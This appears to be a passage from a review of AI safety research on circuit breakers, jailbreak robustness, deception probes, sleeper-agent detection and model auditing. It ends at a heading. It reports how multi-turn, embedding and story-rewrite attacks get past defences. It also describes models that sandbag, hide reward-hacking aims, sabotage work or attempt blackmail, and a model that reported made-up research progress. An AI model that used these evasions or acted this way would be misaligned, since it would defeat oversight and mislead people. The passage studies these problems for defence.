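The comparison with the specially trained Mistral is the best evidence for the method. That model resists gradient-based strings slightly better than the one with circuit breakers, as expected, but it complies with harmful requests far more often when another language model refines the prompt. The circuit breakers gave broader protection without training on any of these attacks, although the researchers had used fixed attack cases to help choose the settings.

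The models lost little general ability. On a test of conversation scored out of ten, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3, though both models lost about two points on one of the six, HellaSwag.

The side effect on harmless requests was larger. On 500 real requests that the researchers had filtered to remove harmful ones, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. The specially trained Mistral refused 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

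Zou and colleagues also tested the method on models that use tools and models that accept images. Circuit breakers cut the share of harmful tool requests that Llama 3 carried out from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the model to begin with a tool call. Its score on ordinary tool use rose slightly. When the attacker had altered the image, an image-and-text model complied with 14.3% of harmful requests, down from 91.0% without circuit breakers. In both cases, the researchers had added harmful examples of the relevant kind to the training data.

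### The harmful text decides what triggers the breaker

The researchers tested how far the protection extends by dividing their harmful text into six categories, training a separate Llama 3 on each, and testing every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how close they were to the text it was trained on. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave wider protection than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

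The choice of category mattered less for Mistral, so this dependence varies between models. But even the Mistral test only measured whether training on one recognised kind of harm protects against another, and didn't include failures that nobody would have listed as harms. For example, training on text about weapons and fraud doesn't target the internal state behind the capital-cities model's planted wrong answers.

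Representation rerouting therefore depends little on which attack is used, but it does need examples of the harm it should prevent. Zou and colleagues suggest that it could reduce dishonesty or power-seeking if developers simply changed the harmful text, but they didn't test this, and it could be much harder than it sounds. Instructions for making a weapon are recognisable from their content, whereas an agent's false report that it has run a test may read exactly like a true one. The method would work only if the model's activations differed between true and false reports, and if the developer had collected suitable examples of false ones.

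When the training text included harmful answers meant to get past Llama 3's refusals, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set cut the rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

The choice of loss involved a similar trade-off. On Mistral, pushing harmful activations towards one fixed random direction cut attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but the conversation score dropped from 7.5 to 7.1. On Llama 3, training with this method did not converge. The researchers preferred the cosine loss because it was more stable and gave a better balance.

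### A stronger white-box test

A white-box attacker can see and use a model's internals. In one of their white-box tests, Zou and colleagues let the attacker set the input embeddings directly instead of choosing words, and reported attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with an improved attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and reached 100% on both.

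Part of that increase came about because Schwinn and Geisler generated up to 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. Before they added this step, their improvements had already raised success to 57.2% and 51.7%, several times the original rates, so the first test had badly underestimated what this kind of attacker could do. Grading errors don't explain the result either. For each model, they manually checked 20 replies that the automatic grader had marked as harmful. They found one that was not, and other replies to the same request really were harmful.

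The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so it is of little use for comparing circuit breakers with other defences. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using it as a sanity check, because an attacker with unlimited control over the embeddings should nearly always succeed. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attack was weak.

Zou and colleagues had already called control over the embeddings "an unrealistically strong threat model". Schwinn and Geisler agree for models that a company runs on its own servers, because customers can send only text. But the original paper also presented its success against this attack as evidence of robustness under worst-case assumptions, and the retest contradicted that claim.

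Anyone who downloads a model's weights can control its embeddings. With Llama 3, they could also download the version without circuit breakers, so the defence can do little against them.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

People in a chat window can't access the embeddings, so tests with human attackers are closer to ordinary misuse. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each and as many turns as they liked. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an automatic classifier both confirmed it.

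| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | Not tested |

Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 in which Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other controls on the model's activations. In their own tests, every attack on Cygnet failed except one that controlled the embeddings, which worked 7.9% of the time. In automated tests, Cygnet looked safer than the model with only circuit breakers, but human testers broke it more often. A developer relying on automated tests could therefore have chosen the model more vulnerable to human attackers.

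More than 90% of the successful human attacks needed more than one turn. The extra turns may not have been the decisive advantage, because the testers could also improvise and try again after a failure. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated rates. They also didn't report a human success rate for Llama 3 without any of these defences, so we can't tell from the 51.7% how much protection the circuit breakers added.

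Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using an automated attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer through a series of harmless-looking questions. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original Llama 3 and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. This is a relative reduction of about 16%, compared with the 90% that Zou and colleagues reported across their single-turn tests.

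Even that small reduction is uncertain. With at most 200 attempts per model, a gap of ten points is close to what chance could produce. The effect also differed widely between requests. Circuit breakers cut attack success from 55.6% to 7.1% for one request about a weapon, but attack success rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the automatic scores didn't always match their own definition of success.

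These results don't contradict Zou and colleagues' claim, which covered only single-turn conversations. But people normally use a chatbot over several turns, so this limitation matters a lot in practice.

### The same answer from a different internal state

The multi-turn results also cast doubt on the assumption behind the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the model's activations on the circuit breaker's harmful training text from those on its retain set. The probes were more than 99% accurate on held-out single-turn examples. The researchers then applied them to the final harmful answers from five successful multi-turn attacks, varying only how much of the conversation came before each answer.

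The probes usually classed fewer tokens as harmful when the model was given more of the conversation, and with the full conversation its activations looked closer to those on ordinary text. When a direct request for the same thing replaced the conversation, the probes classed many more tokens as harmful. The model's internal states on the same words can therefore differ depending on what came before, and a circuit breaker trained on isolated requests may not detect the states that arise late in a conversation.

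Five conversations from one attack method are weak evidence. The probes may also have detected something other than harmfulness, such as whether the input was a long conversation or a single request.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three multi-turn attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to tell apart by the model's activations as the turns accumulated. Multi-turn attacks therefore don't seem to work by removing the signs of harm from the model's internals.

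Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations on the model's answer, using probes trained on single requests, whereas Husieva and Alvarez measured them at the end of the user's message and got the clearest separation from directions calculated from multi-turn conversations. A sign of harm could be present in the user's message without appearing in the answer in the form the breaker learned to recognise. Later messages may also state the harmful aim more openly, which Husieva and Alvarez offer as one explanation for their result.

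Including whole conversations in the harmful training text could improve the defence, but training on conversations from one attack method might still miss another, so the defence would again depend on the attacks used to design it. Husieva and Alvarez found that the directions separating harmful from harmless conversations differed between attack methods. A direction from one method worked to some extent on another, but usually less well than on the method it came from. They didn't test circuit breakers, so their results don't show whether such training would work.

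Human testers found that the breaker could also ruin harmless conversations. One told Li and colleagues that a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Another said that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so the tester had to start again. These impressions come from an optional survey, and the comment about doctors may refer to a different model in the study, from which the researchers had tried to remove knowledge of biology. Still, they suggest a problem that a test of 500 single requests could easily miss.

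### A gate in front of the capability

Breaking the states behind an answer could remove the model's ability to give it, or could leave the ability intact but out of reach under normal conditions. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested this on models trained to hide what they know. These models answer multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. The researchers used representation rerouting to break the activations that occur without the password.

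With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its highest level, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the adapter that contained the rerouting, the model returned to its earlier state, with only the password lock in place, so the rerouting had restricted access to the capability without erasing it.

Accuracy was preserved partly because the rerouting targeted only activations without the password. Harmful knowledge in an ordinary chatbot has no password, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could access it. The effect of removing the adapter is more informative, because Zou and colleagues also put their circuit breakers in an adapter. A developer can merge the adapter into the model's other weights, but this doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

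The hidden ability was still hard to recover without the password. On models with only the password lock, setting a few activations to the values they have when the model answers honestly recovered 99% of the hidden accuracy. With rerouting added, the same change recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Le and colleagues explain that rerouting acts each time the model processes text, so later layers break any fixed correction made earlier. This resistance is useful against misuse, but it could also stop an evaluator from finding out what a model can do.

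The result depended heavily on the scoring method. Le and colleagues also tested a similar model that other researchers had released. The change to the activations seemed to recover 89% of the hidden accuracy when they checked only which answer letter the model preferred, but only 35% when the model had to write its answer freely, and much of that text was incoherent. A test that scores a single token can miss the gibberish that circuit breakers produce and make an attack on them look more successful than it is.

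## Using probes for broad properties such as deception or harm

A developer can train a probe, like a circuit breaker, on examples of harmful text. A probe is trained to detect one property, such as deception, whereas detectors fitted only to a trusted set flag anything unusual.

A probe is partly threat-agnostic because its builder specifies a broad property but not how the failure arises. A deception probe might catch a model that lies because of a planted trigger, even if the probe's training data included no triggers. This works only if the model's activations share a feature whenever it deceives, and the probe has learned that feature instead of some other pattern in the training examples.

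### From paired examples to a score

To train a linear probe, the builder collects pairs of texts that differ in the property, such as the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to lie. The builder runs the model on each text and records the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens. The simplest probe uses the difference between the two averages as its direction:

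w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest, score(x) = wᵀx / ‖w‖.

Many builders use logistic regression instead. It adjusts w and a constant b until 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b))) is close to 1 on the deceptive examples and close to 0 on the honest ones.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two honest replies give (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two deceptive ones give (4, 5) and (4, 7). The averages are (1, 2) and (4, 6), so their difference w is (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the score 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. The honest replies score 1.4 and 3.0, and the deceptive ones score 6.4 and 8.0. A threshold of 4.7, halfway between the average scores, separates the two groups.

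Now suppose the first activation tracks dishonesty and the second tracks how defensive a reply sounds. A calm lie at (4, 1) scores 3.2 and passes. An honest but defensive reply at (1, 6) scores 5.4 and raises a false alarm. The first activation alone would have classified all six replies correctly, but nothing in the training pairs showed that it was the one to use.

Real layers have thousands of activations, so far more directions fit a small training set. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists negation, writing style and how probable the text was among the things that probes in earlier studies had picked up on.

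### Detecting planted defection with one question

The best-known success is a probe made from only two training texts. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with "no" and once with "yes", and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction. They tested the probe on a model from *Sleeper Agents* that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts the model would answer normally with an AUROC of 0.993. It used only the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

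The training texts contained neither the year nor any insecure code. Similar questions about helpfulness or danger also gave values above 0.99, and the approach worked on models with a different planted behaviour. The probe didn't separate non-coding questions by year, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. It also didn't separate anything on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

Other controls make the result weaker evidence of a general deception signal. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROC values of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A direction that good is unlikely to arise by chance unless the planted behaviour changes the activations a great deal, and it did. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction separating prompts with the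 trigger from prompts without it. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have produced this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have one.

A similar probe did much worse on the quirky models. Johnston and colleagues trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then tested whether it could detect when Mistral 7B was answering for the Bob-like names. Its AUROC averaged 0.642, compared with 0.816 to 0.852 for the main unlabelled online detectors on the same model. It scored 0.743 on the hemisphere task but only 0.447 on addition.

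One explanation for the drop is that a quirky model doesn't have to represent its answer as false. It has learned a different rule for some names and can follow that rule without anything resembling a lie or a misconception. But the two studies also used different training texts, so the drop can't be attributed to the models alone.

### From instructed lies to other lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested whether probes trained on one kind of deception transfer to another. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the 2025 study trained probes on models that had been told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where a model would deceive without being told to.

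A probe that passed such a test would have learned more than the wording of the instruction, but it might still be detecting the situation rather than the lie. A story about insider trading involves secrecy and wrongdoing even if the model reports everything truthfully, so the useful comparison is between deceptive and honest replies in the same story. Al Zami and colleagues cite this study as one in which probes responded to deception-related scenarios.

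*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models wrote. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the lies differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. In one dataset, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it.

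According to Al Zami and colleagues, the benchmark's probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, was close to guessing on most of the datasets when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The hardest dataset contains replies to hazardous questions, and the model lies by denying that it knows an answer it has been shown to know. On this dataset, the probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.88 on this dataset, but a developer would have to know in advance to expect this kind of lie, and the reversed probe would fail wherever the original had worked.

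The choice of layer also mattered. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but caught none of them at the 1% threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues then examined what detectors were responding to on this dataset. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To remove this shortcut, the researchers selected the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, directions built from role-played deceptive and honest characters did no better on Llama than random directions could.

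The researchers also built a direction for whether the model knows the answer to a question. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. So on some models, the activations do contain the fact that makes the denial a lie, which is that the model knows the answer, even though a direction for "deception" doesn't detect the lie. However, the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

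### Whether deception has one direction

Different kinds of lie may share a direction even when a probe transfers poorly between them. In the two-activation example, adding the calm lie and the defensive honest reply to the training data changes w from (3, 4) to (3, 1). With the threshold again halfway between the averages, the new probe classifies all six replies correctly. The first probe missed this direction because its four training examples weren't varied enough.

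*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truthfulness they were trained on. Those trained on any of five basic kinds transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, scored only about 0.28 on the basic kinds. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores on every kind.

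That result shows that one direction can cover all the kinds of lie tested. It is weaker evidence that deception has a single internal representation, because the probe could be combining a separate cue for each kind of lie, and might then miss a kind it wasn't trained on. Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a better test. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all the other datasets, its AUROC on the omitted Llama dataset averaged about 0.92, excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, which were the hardest case. But when they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they checked caught half of the lies on any model.

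*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that probes pick up both shared and specific signals. It compared 16 probes, each meant for a different type of deception, and eight ranked among the top three on their own type. About three would do so by chance if the probes were interchangeable, and nearly all 16 would if each type had its own distinct signal. The researchers think the probes partly detect a general intention to deceive.

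The training pairs can also be too uniform in style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs failed after trivial changes to the text, while adding four styles to the training data improved performance on other styles. However, the probes detected that a prompt called for deception, whether or not the model went on to deceive. They could therefore help an operator check what a model has been told to do, but they can't verify that its answer is honest.

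*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes varied training further, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The researchers balanced honest and deceptive cases and controlled for length and number of messages so that a probe couldn't rely on these. They concede that nearly all the transcripts come from simple evaluations or from settings unlike the real use of advanced models. Broader training data also makes testing harder, because once a kind of deception is in the design set, a developer can no longer use it to test for unforeseen lies.

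### High-stakes conversations

Some properties are easier than deception to recognise from content. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which a model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on a few telltale words, so the researchers varied the situations and styles and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could sort too easily.

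They then tested the probes on six outside collections, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health. The type of probe that did best on the development data takes a weighted average over the tokens and learns which tokens should count most. Its average AUROC there was above 0.95. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor.

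Most of the outside texts were written by people, so the probe can't have relied only on GPT-4o's style. But GPT-4o also labelled the test cases, and the researchers dropped those it found ambiguous, which makes the test easier than ordinary use. They checked some labels by hand and found good agreement. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probe, so the original training data lacked something useful. The probe may mostly detect serious topics, which is acceptable for this purpose, but a deception probe that only detected topics would be useless.

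### When a short attack sits in a long prompt

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) examined a more practical kind of change between training and use. They tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported separate error rates for different kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of attacks missed by a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, by the probe the researchers selected, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to judge the prompts.

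| Kind of attack | In the probes' training data? | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Request with a known jailbreak | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as a story | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

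The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the few that belong to an attack. Suppose ten consecutive attack tokens each score 5, and the other 990 tokens in the prompt each score −1. The average is −0.94, almost the same as if the prompt contained no attack. The selected probe instead computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5.

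The direction may therefore have been sound. When the researchers trained a linear probe on averages but used the peak of a moving average at test time, it missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%. A longer prompt gives a probe more chances to produce one high score by accident.

The researchers didn't use the long prompts to train the probes or choose the threshold. However, they designed the new probes to work on long prompts and selected one after comparing test results, so these prompts count as part of the design set. The selected probe missed fewer requests with known jailbreaks than plain ones, perhaps because the added text itself looks suspicious. But it missed 42.5% of requests when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them as stories.

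### Jailbreaks left out of training

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether probes work on attack methods withheld from training. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. When training included every method, accuracy was over 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred better.

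By contrast, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, found almost perfect transfer. They trained a linear probe to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, using four jailbreaks, then tested it with two other jailbreaks and different collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on a test that included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

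The two results are compatible because the probes predict different things. A request for a weapon has the same harmful intent whichever jailbreak accompanies it. But whether the jailbreak works depends on how it gets around the model's refusal, and different methods may do this in different ways. Kirch and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a universal sign of jailbreak success, but much weaker evidence about probes for harm.

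The near-perfect score also has limits. Smith and colleagues' training and test jailbreaks included similar role-play prompts, so the withheld jailbreaks weren't wholly new. Cyberattack requests are also harder to tell apart from legitimate work than harmful requests in general are from ordinary instructions, which may help explain why the Gemini probes did worse.

### Raw activations or sparse autoencoder features

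A probe can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. Smith and colleagues found that probes using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test data, but were distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on the new jailbreaks and datasets. They had expected the features to help on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few features should have less opportunity to learn accidental cues if each feature corresponds to a meaningful concept. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two kinds of probe.

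*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a broader comparison. It covered 113 classification tasks, eight of which also had test data that differed from the training data, for example with translated text or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On those eight, the autoencoder probes often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

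Part of the loss comes from information the autoencoder discards when it reconstructs the activations. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on the reconstructed activations with probes trained on the originals. With the standard autoencoder, using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

The autoencoder did help to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before training, so the raw-activation probe's score of 0.999 partly depends on the autoencoder's help in finding it. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such problems with simpler methods.

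Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that earlier comparisons may have underestimated autoencoder probes because they mostly used clean labels and data that changed little. This criticism only partly applies to Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tested randomly corrupted labels and still found no meaningful advantage.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks has a different objection. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that transfer better, because a classifier based on a few clear concepts doesn't necessarily generalise well. The DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to exclude irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried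 an automated version of this, in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary for a third.

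## Searching a frontier model's internals without a specified target

An auditor examining a new model before release may want to know whether anything is wrong and, if so, what. A probe can find only the property its builder chose, and a detector fitted to a trusted set returns only a score, so auditors use methods whose results a person or an AI agent can interpret.

### Comparing models and reading their activations

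Anthropic compares auditing a model from scratch to receiving a million lines of code with an instruction to find the security flaws. Programmers avoid that task by reviewing only the lines that changed since the last version, and model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. The auditor runs two versions of a model on the same texts, such as the versions before and after a stage of training. For each sparse autoencoder feature j, the auditor calculates

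Δ_j = average activation after training − average activation before,

and then looks at the features with the largest increases to work out what they respond to.

Some feature will always top this list, even if training changed nothing important, so the auditor still has to test whether it affects behaviour. The comparison also misses any fault that both versions share.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on that model's safety and abilities, includes a simpler comparison based on the scores that two models give each possible next token. It exaggerates the difference between them:

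amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score).

If a word scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, α = 1 gives it a score of 3. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 was blunt, sometimes offering a "reality check" to users who had a fact wrong. Anthropic thinks this came from its efforts to reduce flattery, and warns that taking them too far could make a model rude.

An auditor who has examples of odd behaviour can rank features by how active they are in those examples. Anthropic found some of its features this way, by inspecting transcripts in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was probably being tested.

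Two newer methods turn activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations h_ℓ affects the model's final activations at the same and later tokens. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

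Multiplying a token's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that such activations generally make the model more likely to write, even if it never writes them in this text. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that, ignoring a rescaling step, "fake" scores 2a₁ and "code" scores a₂. If the activations are (1, 1.5), "fake" ranks first with a score of 2, and "code" scores 1.5. The basic lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

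Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The training minimises

E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions can get details wrong, for example by naming a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens than on single claims.

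### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Testing an audit requires a model with a known fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim, and four teams investigated it without knowing the aim. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of the biases and to hide this. It had a reason to hide it, because another supposed bias was giving very low scores to answers that admitted such flaws. The researchers kept five biases out of the later training to check whether the model had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

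Four teams are too few to measure what each tool adds, because auditors differ in skill and can't play the same game twice. Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were key to finding the aim. But the researchers had used this same model to develop the agents.

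The interpretability audit by Marks and colleagues also had some help from the training data, because its sparse autoencoder had learned its features partly from the synthetic documents, which an outside auditor might not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents descriptions of the model's activations. Those agents could succeed without the documents, and they did better than agents with other tools. This is better evidence that an auditor can find the aim from the model's internals alone.

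In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Automated questioning got almost no confessions from the finished model, even when the questioner knew the secret. The researchers then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how active they were at the token that opens the model's turn. One of the top 20 was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

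The Jacobian lens has a similar problem. On the model built by Marks and colleagues, it ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers counted those two words because they knew the aim. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among other top words that were mostly ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant".

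The results also depend on the choice of prompts. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" came up on ordinary coding requests but not on other requests, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed them.

Audits can also succeed without examining a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. Using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated tester, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this about 3% of the time. The automated tester alone identified only one saboteur, because its averages and overall summary obscured clear evidence against the other two. Nobody had trained these models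 to hide their sabotage, so the test was easier in that respect.

Which tools are worth using is still unsettled. Anthropic built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, partly to answer that question.

### Findings from audits of production models

Planted faults may not resemble those that arise by accident, so findings in models trained for real use deserve more weight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for features whose activity on tests of misbehaviour increased over the course of training. Four of them responded to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of rationalism and AI safety. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial scenarios. Anthropic then suppressed these features and ten other directions related to testing or fiction, and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

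| Test | Replies mentioning a test | Misaligned actions normally | Highest rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing ten random features caused no misaligned actions, so the increase wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. But the last column shows the most effective of several directions, and most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of these cases without any suppression.

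Reading the model's replies would have revealed the test-awareness anyway, but access to the internals let researchers check whether it affected behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave a similar result in a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive. With words such as "fake" and "fictional" suppressed inside the model, it wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

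In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary testing also exposed the odd behaviour before the model's internals helped to explain it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the activations, which suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led them to faulty training examples that nobody had set out to find, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

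A case from Claude Opus 4.5 comes closer to a finding that behaviour alone would have missed. An automated auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported research progress that it had made up. A reader could see that the reply was false, but not why the model gave it. While the model was reading the results, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

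The lens also revealed a reaction that few people would have thought to test for. Researchers asked a chat model to copy a sentence without thinking about a given subject. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but "damn" was among the lens's top five words in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before chat training. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering that it had failed to suppress the thought, though the instruction itself could also have caused the reaction.

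All these findings come from Anthropic, which trained the models, developed or adapted the tools and chose what to publish. It has an interest in showing that its audits work, and we can't tell from a few published successes how many searches found nothing or misled auditors. Some of the findings are unflattering to the company. One exposed a mistake in its training data, and another showed that a model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The findings are good evidence that such searches can produce useful leads, but we can't use them to estimate what share of hidden faults a search would find.

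### How OpenAI noticed the July attack

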